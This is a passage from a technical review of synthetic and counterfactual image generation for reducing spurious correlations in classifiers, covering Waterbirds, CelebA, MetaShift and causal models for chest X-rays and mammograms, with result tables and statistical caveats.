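On Waterbirds, overall accuracy was 62.2% with real images alone, 71.4% after adding the edits and 80.7% with the penalty. Enlarging or shrinking the masked object by 30% lowered accuracy by less than one point, so the mask can be rough. On the bird species and wildlife-camera datasets, the penalty added less than a point. The penalty does not cover traces that the autoencoder leaves on the bird. A low gradient guarantees only that small changes to the background have little effect, which does not cover large changes such as replacing a sea with a forest. For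 edits that repaint the bird, the penalty would discourage the model from using the part of the image that determines the label.

Xing and colleagues also mixed generated images with real ones. They trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs, using data in which the direction of the X-ray beam was a spurious attribute. Under the strongest bias, changing the direction with their editor altered 59% of predictions. This fell to 12% after they added copies edited to reverse the direction. A test like this can rule out a source cue only if the generator produced both images being compared. Otherwise, a classifier that had learned one rule for originals and the opposite rule for edited copies would give both versions the same answer and appear unbiased.

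### Tests to run before and after training

The first check, which needs no training, is to count the labels for each combination of background and source, as in the first table, and calculate how accurately a classifier could predict the label from those two facts alone. If the two classes are equally large and this accuracy is close to 50%, artifacts are of little use as a cue.

A linear probe then shows whether the classifier's features distinguish real images from synthetic ones. The probe is a linear classifier trained on half of the vectors from the layer before the output and tested on the other half. It should use equal numbers of real and synthetic images, all from the same group. If groups are mixed, the probe can succeed by recognizing the group, since every landbird on land in the filled set is real. The 1,057 real photographs of waterbirds on water allow a margin of error of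 about three percentage points, compared with about 13 for the 56 of waterbirds on land. Accuracy near 50% is reassuring, but high accuracy calls for a further test because it shows only that the information is available, not that the classifier uses it.

To test whether a classifier uses generator artifacts, one can pass real test photographs through the generator's autoencoder, or through the editor with no change requested, and compares the predictions before and after. The predictions should stay the same if the classifier uses the bird or only the background. But if it was trained with synthetic images filling the rare groups and learned to use background and artifacts together, it would start calling landbirds on land "waterbirds". It would also classify real waterbirds on land more accurately after they passed through the autoencoder, which would be hard to explain in any other way.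 Slightly blurred or compressed copies are a useful control, because any loss of detail can change a few predictions.

A classifier trained only on the synthetic images and tested on real validation images is also a useful baseline. If the classifier trained on the mixture does worse than this baseline on the rarest group, as it did on CelebA, mixing in the real images is harmful and they should be used in a separate training stage.

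## Counterfactual medical images from causal generative models

Medical images are harder to edit than Waterbirds images because their attributes affect each other as well as the image. In a Waterbirds image, one can replace the sea behind a gull without changing anything else. In chest X-rays, older patients are more likely to have a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the fluid compresses the lungs, which also shrink with age. The disease can also affect how a hospital takes the X-ray. Xing and colleagues give the example of patients with a severe effusion, who are less mobile and therefore more often lie down for the X-ray instead of standing. A model that removes the effusion must either leave the patient lying down or show them standing, and the right choice depends on what the image is for.

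A classifier trained at one hospital often does worse at another, where scanners and patient populations differ. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 82 studies that use causal models to address this problem. The hope is that a disease affects the body in the same way whichever scanner is used, while a link between the disease and a mark left by one scanner disappears at the next hospital.

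### Abduction, action and prediction

Sauer and Geiger's separate generators are based on the idea of a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For an X-ray, the direct causes might be the scanner and the patient's sex, age and disease, and a causal graph draws an arrow from each of them to the image. The noise term, or patient term, covers the rest of the patient's anatomy and position.

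Suppose the average brightness of an X-ray follows the rule

$$\text{brightness} = 10 \times \text{scanner} + 4 \times \text{disease} + \text{patient term}$$

where "scanner" is 1 for a certain machine and 0 for another, and "disease" is 1 if the patient has the disease. An image has a brightness of 17, and both are present. Finding its brightness on the other machine takes three steps:

1. Abduction works out the patient term from the image: 17 − 10 − 4 = 3.
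2. Action sets the scanner to 0 and leaves the disease at 1.
3. Prediction applies the rule again with the same patient term: 0 + 4 + 3 = 7.

This is a counterfactual about one patient because the patient term stays at 3; a newly drawn term would give a result for another patient with the same disease.

### How deep models recover the patient term

An image has thousands of pixels, and nobody can write down the rule that produces them. In 2020, Pawlowski and colleagues built structural causal models in which neural networks learn the rules. For single numbers such as age, they used invertible functions, which allow an exact calculation of the noise term. For images, they used a VAE and split the patient term into two parts: a code z, which the encoder estimates from the image, and a leftover ε for every pixel. The decoder predicts a mean μ and a spread σ for each pixel from the code and the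 attributes a, so that

$$x = \mu(z, a) + \sigma(z, a)\odot\epsilon$$

Abduction encodes the image to get z, then solves for ε. Prediction decodes the same z and ε with the changed attributes. For example, if a pixel has a value of 120 and the decoder predicts a mean of 117 with a spread of 2, then ε is (120 − 117) / 2 = 1.5. If, for a new scanner, the decoder predicts a mean of 90 with the same spread, the pixel becomes 90 + 1.5 × 2 = 93.

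This early version worked at low resolution. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues, 2023) replaced the VAE with a hierarchical one, whose many layers of codes can store much more of the patient's anatomy. The paper also addressed abduction, which may recover the wrong codes in an ordinary VAE because different codes can explain the data equally well. Its second design narrows the possibilities by making the expected codes depend on the attributes. The codes then have to change with the attributes during an edit, and only the noise within each layer stays the same.

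A diffusion model can use its own starting noise as the patient term. The method in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* runs the denoising steps backwards, without any randomness, until the image has turned into noise. With the original attributes as the condition c, each step first estimates the clean image and then moves to the next noise level:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

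Here α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Denoising from the final noise with changed attributes gives the counterfactual.

In practice, the recovered patient term contains information about the attributes, although it should not. Xing and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from the patient terms recovered by one version of their chest X-ray model. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 97% for the direction of the X-ray beam, 76% for sex and 57% for effusion, where 50% is chance. In the brightness example, this would be like part of the scanner's 10 ending up in the patient term, so that setting the scanner to 0 would not remove its whole effect.

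### Three ways to change an attribute

Many medical studies use the word "counterfactual" for any edited image, whether or not a causal model is involved. In September 2026, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested whether the causal model makes a difference when the images go into a training set. They compared three ways of choosing the attributes for an edited image:

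- The deterministic approach changes one attribute and keeps all the others.
- The undirected approach changes one attribute and redraws every attribute that is statistically related to it.
- The causal approach changes one attribute and updates only its effects.

The brightness example shows how they differ. Suppose the hospital uses the first scanner for every patient with the disease and for nobody else, so disease determines the scanner. The original brightness is again 17.

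| Approach | Brightness after removing the disease | Brightness after changing the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 13 | 7 |
| Undirected | 3 | 3 |
| Causal | 3 | 7 |

If the aim is to show what would have happened to this patient, the causal approach gives the correct result in both columns. The undirected approach changes the patient from diseased to healthy when the scanner changes. An image made that way would harm training if it were still labeled "disease".

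Earlier work mostly took the deterministic approach. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Ktena and colleagues reported in 2024 that synthetic images made classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue slides more accurate and fairer. The diffusion models that generated these images did not represent how the attributes affect each other.

### What the causal graph adds to training

Ibrahim and colleagues used about 187,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. In their causal graph, age affects effusion, and both affect lung volume. Sex affects the image but has no link to the other attributes. They then sampled the training data so that sex was spuriously correlated with effusion. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion.

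They trained a hierarchical VAE on the biased data for each approach. Each model then made one synthetic image per real image, with the link between sex and effusion reversed to balance the combined set. The models did this both by editing real images and by generating new ones from random codes. They then trained an effusion classifier on the real and synthetic images and tested it on unbiased data. They also repeated everything with most of the labels hidden.

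The table gives the classifier's AUC. The first three columns are averages over bias levels of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and the last is the paper's average over all 21 settings.

| Synthetic images | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 80.4% | 75.4% | 78.9% |
| New, deterministic | 86.8% | 81.9% | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| New, undirected | 86.8% | 84.4% | 80.6% | 82.2% |
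| New, causal | 86.4% | 83.9% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| Edited, deterministic | 86.5% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Edited, undirected | 87.5% | 83.9% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
| Edited, causal | 87.1% | 84.0% | 79.1% | 81.7% |

On average, synthetic images helped by up to 3.4 points. The direction of the arrows hardly affected accuracy, since the causal and undirected approaches are within 0.2 points of each other in the last column. Both beat the deterministic approach by between one and two points, mainly when labels were scarce. Modeling the relationships among age, effusion and lung volume probably helps fill in missing labels, whichever way the arrows point.

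When all the labels were available, the gains were small and inconsistent. At a bias level of 0.9, new images from the causal model lowered the AUC from 85.1% to 83.5%.

Much of the benefit also seems to have little to do with the spurious attribute. At a bias level of 0.5, sex and effusion are unrelated, so there is no bias to remove. Yet with 1% of the labels, new images from the causal model raised the AUC from 78.3% to 87.2%, a larger gain than at any higher bias level. The gain may simply come from training on more labelled images.

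At a bias level of 1, where every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion, synthetic images barely helped. Edited images from the causal model raised the AUC from 50.3% to 52.7%, only slightly above chance. CAMEL improved skin-lesion classification even though no malignant lesion in the training data had a bandage, but its translator could learn what a bandage looks like from benign lesions. In the effusion data at a bias level of 1, neither class contains both sexes, so no model can separate the differences caused by sex from those caused by disease.

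Edited images worked slightly better than new ones when all the labels were available, but new images worked better when few were. Ibrahim and colleagues' explanation is that edited images look more realistic because each starts from a real X-ray, but add little variety when there are few labelled X-rays to edit.

### When the direction of the arrows matters

The causal approach more clearly outperforms the undirected one at keeping the patient's other attributes unchanged. When the models added or removed an effusion, the patient's apparent age was off by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected approach, 3.8 with the causal one and 3.5 with the deterministic one. Effusion is more common in older patients, so the undirected model tends to make a patient look younger when it removes the disease. Its synthetic images therefore strengthen the link between age and effusion, and they also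 weaken the link between sex and effusion.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained a classifier on CheXpert with 10% of the labels and tested it on MIMIC, a dataset from another hospital. They measured the age gap, which is the difference in AUC between the classifier's best and worst age groups.

| Synthetic images | AUC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 8.7 points |
| New, deterministic | 89.2% | 5.5 points |
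| New, undirected | 89.0% | 7.0 points |
| New, causal | 89.2% | 5.2 points |
| Edited, deterministic | 89.1% | 6.2 points |
| Edited, undirected | 89.4% | 7.7 points |
| Edited, causal | 89.7% | 6.7 points |

The undirected approach reduced the age gap least, but the deterministic approach reduced it about as much as the causal one and needed no graph. Removing an effusion should not change a patient's age, and keeping all other attributes fixed is enough to ensure that.

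Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that causal models bring tangible benefits if the causal graph is right, but that a deterministic or undirected approach may be safer if the graph is uncertain. Their results support a narrower case for causal models. Modelling how attributes are related helps when labels are scarce, and the direction of the graph's arrows prevents changes to attributes that should stay the same. No single result here requires both, so a causal model is mainly useful for combining the two advantages.

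### Pairing images across scanners

A causal model can also produce matched images for a network that trains without diagnostic labels. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, pair each scan with a version that looks as if it came from another scanner. They train the network to represent the two versions similarly, using the same kind of contrastive loss as Yadav and colleagues.

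Their causal graph for mammograms contains only the scanner, so the generator needs no diagnoses. The patient term covers everything else about the image, which is acceptable because they change only the scanner.

Roschewitz and colleagues separated the effect of pairing from the effect of extra images. They trained one network on real scans alone, another on real and generated scans as unrelated images, and a third on the same real and generated scans in pairs. Pairing gave the most consistent gains. To see why, they trained a classifier to identify the scanner from each network's features. Its accuracy was 85% with real scans alone, 87% with unpaired generated scans and 68% with pairs. Adding the generated images without pairing them therefore did not make the network ignore the scanner. Similarly, in Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen's experiment, extra compressed portraits did little until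 a penalty linked them to their originals.

The gains were largest for rare scanners and when labels were few. In the mammogram dataset, one scanner model produced 90% of the images. With 2,230 labelled images, pairing raised the AUC for breast density by three points on one rare scanner and by about one point on two others. On mammograms from another country, the gain was four to six points with about 560 to 1,120 labels. With tens of thousands of labels, the methods often performed about equally well, presumably because the classifier could then learn each scanner's peculiarities from the labels.

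The generator did not have to be very good. Roschewitz and colleagues compared three versions, whose images passed as coming from the requested scanner 49%, 77% and 96% of the time. Training with images from even the worst version worked at least as well as training without generated images, and the best version added up to four more points on the rarest scanner. All three preserved the patient's anatomy very well, which probably matters more than matching the scanner. If a generator erased a tumor while changing the scanner, the pair would train the network to ignore tumors.

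The method is also cheap. The researchers generated over a million mammograms in less than seven hours on one consumer graphics card.

They tried the same approach with sex, pairing each chest X-ray with a version showing the other sex. Pneumonia detection had been less accurate for women. With few labels, its AUC for women rose by two points on one dataset and five on another. On a third dataset, the gap narrowed partly because results for men became slightly worse. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn more generally that forcing a network to ignore differences between populations can remove information that helps with diagnosis.

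### Pairing pixels for lung outlines

*Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from whole images to single pixels. The task is to outline the lungs in chest X-rays. An effusion makes part of the lung opaque, so models often leave that part out. The researchers generate three versions of each X-ray: one as if taken with a different scanner, one with the effusion added or removed, and one with both changes. The loss pulls together the vectors of pixels at the same place in the body, so a point in the lung should get a similar vector with or without fluid over it.

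They then fine-tuned each network on X-rays with hand-drawn outlines, of which they had only 70. The table gives the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the sum of their areas. "Automatic outlines" are lung outlines drawn by another AI system for the whole dataset.

| Training before fine-tuning | All patients | Patients with effusion |
|---|---|---|
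| None | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Pixel pairs, ordinary distortions only | 92.3% | 90.3% |
| Pixel pairs with counterfactuals, two versions at a time | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| Automatic outlines, ordinary training | 93.7% | 92.0% |
| Automatic outlines and counterfactual pairs, two versions at a time | 93.2% | 91.4% |
| Automatic outlines and counterfactual pairs, all versions at once | 93.9% | 92.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on pixel pairs, with or without counterfactuals. Counterfactuals add half a point overall without automatic outlines, and at best about a quarter of a point with them. Scores vary by two or three points between test splits, so neither gain is convincing. The paper states that both methods using automatic outlines beat ordinary training on the same outlines, but the one that compares two versions at a time scored lower than ordinary training.

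### Adapting a pretrained X-ray generator

Few hospitals have enough labelled images to train a causal generator from scratch. Xing and colleagues therefore start from a generator that already produces chest X-rays and adapt it with LoRA to take attributes such as sex and effusion as inputs. If a new hospital's images look different, they also retrain the autoencoder. When trained on 5% of the new hospital's images, the adapted model successfully changed the direction of the X-ray beam in 99% of cases, compared with 68% for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

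In their experiment with beam direction as the spurious attribute, adding edited images made the effusion classifier's predictions much more stable under further edits, but the results on real X-rays were less impressive. The table shows results for the strongest bias, with every augmented set twice the size of the original. The gap is the difference in AUC between the two beam directions.

| Training images | AUC on real X-rays | Gap on real X-rays | Predictions changed by the editor |
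|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data only | 70.3% | 8.4 points | 59% |
| With copies of rare combinations | 73.4% | 3.0 points | 47% |
| With standard distortions | 71.4% | 3.6 points | 66% |
| With counterfactuals | 71.2% | 7.1 points | 12% |

Repeating the rare images gave the highest AUC and the smallest gap on real X-rays, although the AUCs differ by no more than the variation between runs. Counterfactuals had a clear advantage only when the test images were also counterfactuals. Xing and colleagues used different versions of their generator for training and testing so that the classifier could not do well just by fitting one generator's output. But the two versions belong to the same family and may leave similar traces in their images. The classifier's stability on edited images therefore does not establish that it performs more evenly across real patients.

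### Attribute amplification

A hierarchical VAE that has only learned to reproduce images may ignore a changed attribute. One remedy is to fine-tune it with classifiers that check whether every attribute in the edited image matches its label. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues found in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* that after this fine-tuning, changing one attribute exaggerates the others.

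Suppose a patient has a mild effusion, labelled only "effusion", and the classifier gives it a probability of 65%. Even if the generator is meant to change only the patient's race, fine-tuning rewards it for raising that probability towards 100%, so the edited X-ray shows a more severe effusion than the original. Similarly, a healthy patient's edited X-ray looks healthier than the original.

To fix this, the researchers use the label as the target only for the attribute that should change. For the others, they use the classifier's prediction on the original image, here 65%. On real chest X-rays, their disease classifier had an AUC of 94.2%. On images with only the sex changed, the AUC rose to 97.8% with the original fine-tuning, a sign that the disease had become more obvious than in real patients. With the new targets, it was 94.5%.

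Xia and colleagues also trained classifiers on edited images alone and tested them on real ones, which shows how much the exaggeration matters for training.

| Training images | AUC for sex | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Sex changed, original fine-tuning | 79.6% | 89.8% |
| Sex changed, new targets | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Disease changed, no fine-tuning | 98.1% | 30.4% |
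| Disease changed, original fine-tuning | 95.2% | 88.8% |
| Disease changed, new targets | 99.5% | 90.0% |

The new targets helped in every comparison, but the attribute the generator had changed was still harder to learn from its images than from real ones. The 30.4% is worse than chance. Without fine-tuning, the generator often left the disease unchanged in images that were given the opposite label, so the classifier probably learned to associate the disease with the wrong label.

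Diffusion models have the same problem for another reason. Their guidance scale strengthens all the attributes in the condition, including those that should stay the same. In one mammogram, raising it to change the density of the breast also added circular skin markers. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* gives each group of attributes m its own scale w_m:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + \sum_m w_m\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c_m) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

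where c_m contains only the attributes in that group. One group holds the changed attribute and its effects and gets a high scale, while the other holds everything else and gets a low one. When the model changed the sex in chest X-rays, ordinary guidance raised the AUC for attributes that should have stayed the same by 10.7 points. Separate scales reduced this to 0.6. The method needs no retraining, but someone has to decide which attributes belong in which group, and that again depends on the causal graph.

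### A wrong or incomplete graph

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong causal graph on colored digits, where they had set the true causes. With the right graph, the causal approach was always best or not significantly worse than the best. When they reversed the graph's arrows, the causal approach did about as badly as the worse of the other two approaches on every measure.

A model can also be wrong because it omits a cause. Suppose the first scanner in the brightness example adds only 6, but the hospital uses it for heavier patients, whose weight adds another 4. A model that omits weight would attribute all 10 to the scanner. Changing the scanner would then also make the patient look thinner. If weight affects the diagnosis, the edited image could need a different label. Xing and colleagues point out that images and labels alone cannot rule out such hidden causes.

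### No true counterfactuals to compare with

A hospital could check how well a model simulates a change of scanner by X-raying the same patient on two machines. It cannot X-ray the same patient as the other sex, or both with and without a disease at the same moment. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests such as composition, effectiveness and reversibility, and on classifiers to judge whether an attribute has changed.

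The measured success rate depends heavily on the classifier used. For effusion edits, Xing and colleagues' own classifiers gave success rates of 99% for a fine-tuned hierarchical VAE and 66% for their model. With six public classifiers, the rates were 63% to 77% for the VAE and 32% to 47% for their model. All six ranked the methods similarly, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single success rate. Even the ranking may favor the VAE unfairly, because the VAE was fine-tuned to produce edits that classifiers would count as successful. Without fine-tuning, its success rate was 26% to 44%.

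A perfect fit to the data would not settle the matter either. Suppose the patient term makes an image brighter on one machine and darker on the other:

$$\text{brightness} = \begin{cases} 4 \times \text{disease} + \text{patient term} & \text{if scanner} = 0\\ 10 + 4 \times \text{disease} - \text{patient term} & \text{if scanner} = 1\end{cases}$$

If patient terms are spread symmetrically around zero, this rule produces the same distribution of brightness values as the original one for every combination of scanner and disease. With one image per patient, no amount of data could distinguish the two rules. But under this rule, the image with a brightness of 17 has a patient term of −3, and its brightness on the other machine would be 1 instead of 7.

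## Measuring the gain against reweighting and group-robust training

On the standard versions of the datasets, training with generated images has not clearly beaten methods that use only real images. The table lists worst-group accuracy for both kinds of method, ordered by the group labels they need. "Validation" and "training" indicate which images need group labels.

| Method | Group labels | Synthetic images | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
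|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | No | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| MaskTune | None | No | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
| DISC | None | No | 88.7% | – | 73.5% |
| SAGE | None | Yes | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| JTT | Validation | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 64.6% |
| DaC | Validation | No | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | No | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| POTER (2026) | Validation | No | 90.9% | 90.4% | – |
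| DDB | Validation | Yes | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | No | 89.9% | 88.9% | – |
| Hierarchical Group DRO (2026) | Training and validation | No | 90.8% | 90.4% | – |
| SCER (2025) | Training and validation | No | 91.2% | 91.4% | – |
| Clustered DreamBooth | Training | Yes | 88.1% | 84.1% | – |

Luo et al. and Yazdan Parast et al. took most of their baseline scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods. MaskTune hides the image regions that a trained classifier relied on most, then trains the classifier further. DISC searches for concepts whose link to the label is unstable and mixes images to balance them. DaC combines the object in one real image with the background of another.

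DDB beats last-layer retraining by 0.1 points on Waterbirds, a difference of less than one test image. On CelebA, the best generative score is 2.5 points below last-layer retraining and 5.6 below SCER. The generative methods lead only on MetaShift, where all the test animals are on shelves, a setting that does not appear in the training data. Even there, DaC comes within three points of DDB by recombining real images.

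The generative methods also lose more average accuracy on CelebA. DDB's average fell from 96.0% with ordinary training to 87.3%, and SAGE's fell from 95.5% to 90.1%, while Group DRO averages 93.9%. If DDB's average covers the whole test set, DDB classifies about 78 more blond men correctly than ordinary training but makes about 1,700 more errors overall.

SAGE is the strongest of the methods that use no group labels, although its margin over DISC on Waterbirds is only 0.8 points.

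### Recent methods that use only real images

Jo and colleagues extend Group DRO to allow for the possibility that a few photographs misrepresent their group. During training, their hierarchical version shifts each image's feature vector in the direction that raises the loss, by up to

$$\epsilon_g = \frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where n_g is the size of the group and ε is a constant, so images from small groups can shift further. Like a generator, this adds variety to the rare group, but it does so in the network's internal representation. On the version of CelebA where only the test set's blond men wear glasses, it reached 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for Group DRO.

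POTER, from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, gives each training image its own weight. Within each class, it computes the cheapest way to match the feature vectors of the training images to those of validation images that emphasize the rare groups. This yields a score f_i, which is low when training image i resembles the validation images. The weight is

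$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-f_j/\tau)}$$

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. If uniform weights equal 1, waterbirds on land average 10.2 and landbirds on land 0.3. The classifier then needs only one ordinary training run with these weights.

POTER also tolerates wrong labels. With 30% of the Waterbirds training labels flipped, it reached 85.3%, while Group DRO fell to 52.2%. This could be useful with generated images, since an edit that fails to replace the original bird produces a mislabeled image.

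*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SCER, which adds two terms to the worst-group loss. SCER averages the feature vectors of each group and uses the differences between these averages to find one direction that separates backgrounds and another that separates classes. One term penalizes the final layer for following the background direction, and the other rewards it for following the class direction.

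Park and colleagues also report 86.7% on MetaShift, but they use a different version of the dataset, from *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That version has 2,276 training images and 874 test images. Ordinary training already reaches 82.6% on it, which is higher than DDB's score on the shelf version.

### When the rare groups almost disappear

Generation outperforms the other methods by a wide margin when the training set has hardly any images of the rare groups. Basu and colleagues compared methods on the original datasets and on versions with the bias ratio raised to 0.999. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy on the original dataset, then on the 0.999 version. SELF is a form of last-layer retraining that needs few group labels.

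| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 → 29.0% | 47.8 → 31.7% | 74.3 → 31.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4 → 23.5% | 88.9 → 27.2% | 81.6 → 30.5% |
| SELF | 93.0 → 25.5% | 83.9 → 45.6% | 65.9 → 0.6% |
| Unmodified Stable Diffusion | 74.6 → 69.9% | 76.4 → 77.1% | 62.0 → 67.8% |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 → 84.2% | 84.1 → 81.8% | 76.0 → 60.5% |

Group DRO beats clustered DreamBooth on all three original datasets but loses to it by 30 to 61 points at the higher ratio. A reversal this large is unlikely to be chance. At that ratio, a dataset the size of Waterbirds has only about five minority images, so reweighting has very few examples to upweight.

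Still, the baselines might have scored higher with better settings. Group DRO scored below ordinary training on every dataset at the higher ratio, which suggests that it memorized the few rare images. Early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights can help prevent this. Basu and colleagues ran the baselines from existing code and describe no search for better settings at the new ratio, though they did not tune their own method either.

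Their method also benefited from an extra loss that pulls images of the same class together. On UTKFace at the higher ratio, this loss raised clustered DreamBooth from 49.6% to 60.5%, a gain equal to more than a third of its 30-point lead over Group DRO. On Waterbirds, the loss added less than one point.

The comparison also omits standard last-layer retraining. The usual Waterbirds validation set has 133 images of waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the original training set. Even a network trained without minority images learns to recognize birds, so refitting its final layer on those validation images might work well. The case for generating images is stronger when no real minority images exist, but without them there is also no way to measure whether generation worked.

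### The generator's outside knowledge

At the higher ratio, most of clustered DreamBooth's lead over Group DRO comes from Stable Diffusion's pretraining. On CelebA, clustered DreamBooth led Group DRO by 54.6 points, and unmodified Stable Diffusion, which was not trained on any of the dataset, led it by 49.9. On Waterbirds, the leads were 60.7 and 46.4 points. Fine-tuning accounts for the rest, apart from any contribution from the training recipe.

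The baselines also use outside data, because their classifiers start from weights pretrained on ImageNet. But Stable Diffusion was trained on a far larger collection, which includes many blond men. Using that extra data is legitimate for someone who needs a working classifier, though it means the comparison is partly between different amounts of training data.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) proposes searching the generator's training data for suitable real photographs, and finds that training on these works better than training on synthetic images. One could run this test on Waterbirds, since the web has plenty of photographs of geese on lawns. Generation would have a clearer advantage when the generator's training data is private or lacks the needed combinations. Another control would be to train a simple classifier on CLIP features, since Basu and colleagues already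 use CLIP to filter their images. The comparisons for DDB, SAGE and clustered DreamBooth include neither control.

### How much the images contribute

The results in the first table combine the effects of new images and the training recipe. Luo and colleagues separated these effects for SAGE by adding synthetic images to ordinary training without refitting the final layer, and by refitting the final layer of a network trained only on real images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the best result from the three sizes they tried for the synthetic refitting set.

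| Training images | Images for refitting the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Real and untargeted synthetic | None | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| Real and targeted synthetic | None | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Real | Real, balanced by group | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Real | Synthetic, balanced by cluster | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
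| Real and targeted synthetic | Synthetic, balanced by cluster | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

On Waterbirds, adding targeted images to the training set gained 4.3 points, and refitting the last layer gained another 12.0. In the opposite order, refitting gained 15.4 points and the extra images only 0.9. On CelebA, the extra images gained 5.2 points before refitting and 3.1 after it. On MetaShift, they gained 6.1 and 5.7, so new training images seem most useful there.

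Even the 4.3 points are uncertain, because Luo and colleagues ran that comparison with only one random seed, and ordinary training's score on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 4.2 points over three runs.

The synthetic images contributed more by replacing labelled ones. On Waterbirds, refitting on 468 synthetic images came within about one point of refitting on 532 real images with group labels. The 20-point lead for synthetic images on CelebA was measured against an unusually weak real-image baseline. Luo and colleagues refitted the layer once, without the repeated subsampling and penalty on large weights that Kirichenko and colleagues used. The original procedure reaches 88.3%, more than the full SAGE method.

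Accuracy also varied with the number of synthetic images per cluster group in the refitting set, from 84.1% to 88.6% on Waterbirds and from 62.6% to 73.4% on MetaShift. Someone without group labels would have no direct way to find the best number.

The training recipe also makes it harder to credit DDB's gains to its edited images. On Waterbirds, Yazdan Parast and colleagues multiplied the average loss on the edited images by 6 for one class and 10 for the other, then added both to the ordinary loss. They chose the weights by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. A useful control would apply the same weights to the real minority images. On CelebA, they cut the non-blond training images from 138,503 to 24,267 to match the number of blond images. Balancing the classes may account for part of the rise from 42.2% to 85.8%.

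### What 180 blond men can show

CelebA's test set has 19,962 portraits, but only 180 show blond men, who are usually the worst group. If a classifier gets a share p of n test images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.858 \times 0.142}{180}} \approx 0.026$$

for DDB's 85.8%. That is 2.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 90%. The spread of 1.4 points that Yazdan Parast and colleagues report covers only variation between training runs. More runs would not remove the sampling error, because every run uses the same 180 men.

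The two methods share a test set of 180 men, so the difference in scores needed to rule out chance at the usual 95% level depends on how many men the two classifiers disagree on. If they disagree on 20, a difference of about five points is enough. Two methods near this level with separate test sets of 180 men each would need a difference of about seven points. The exact figure for a shared test set requires each classifier's predictions, which a table of accuracies doesn't give.

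| CelebA comparison | Difference | Blond men |
|---|---|---|
| DDB over SAGE | 0.1 points | Less than 1 |
| DDB over clustered DreamBooth | 1.7 points | 3 |
| Last-layer retraining over DDB | 2.5 points | 4 or 5 |
| Group DRO over DDB | 3.1 points | 5 or 6 |
| SCER over DDB | 5.6 points | 10 |
| SAGE over MaskTune | 7.7 points | 14 |
| DDB over ERM | 43.6 points | 78 |

The first four differences could all be due to chance. SCER's lead over DDB is borderline, but the gain over ordinary training is clearly real. So the CelebA results can't be used to rank the three generative methods, and they are only weak evidence that last-layer retraining or Group DRO beats them.

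Waterbirds gives more precise estimates. It has 642 test images in each waterbird group, for a standard error of about one point at 93% accuracy, so SAGE's 3.4-point deficit to last-layer retraining is probably real. MetaShift's test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so DDB's 2.9-point lead over DaC amounts to six to eight animals. Its validation set has just 34 cats, and tuning on it is largely guesswork because a single image changes cat accuracy by 2.9 points.

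### Different scores for the same baseline

Baseline results vary between papers, often by more than new methods differ from each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy as each paper lists it.

| Paper | ERM, Waterbirds | Group DRO, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | Group DRO, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 90.6% | 47.7% | 89.3% |
| Basu and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
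| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 78.6% | 62.6% | 89.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.9% | 44.6% | 88.9% |
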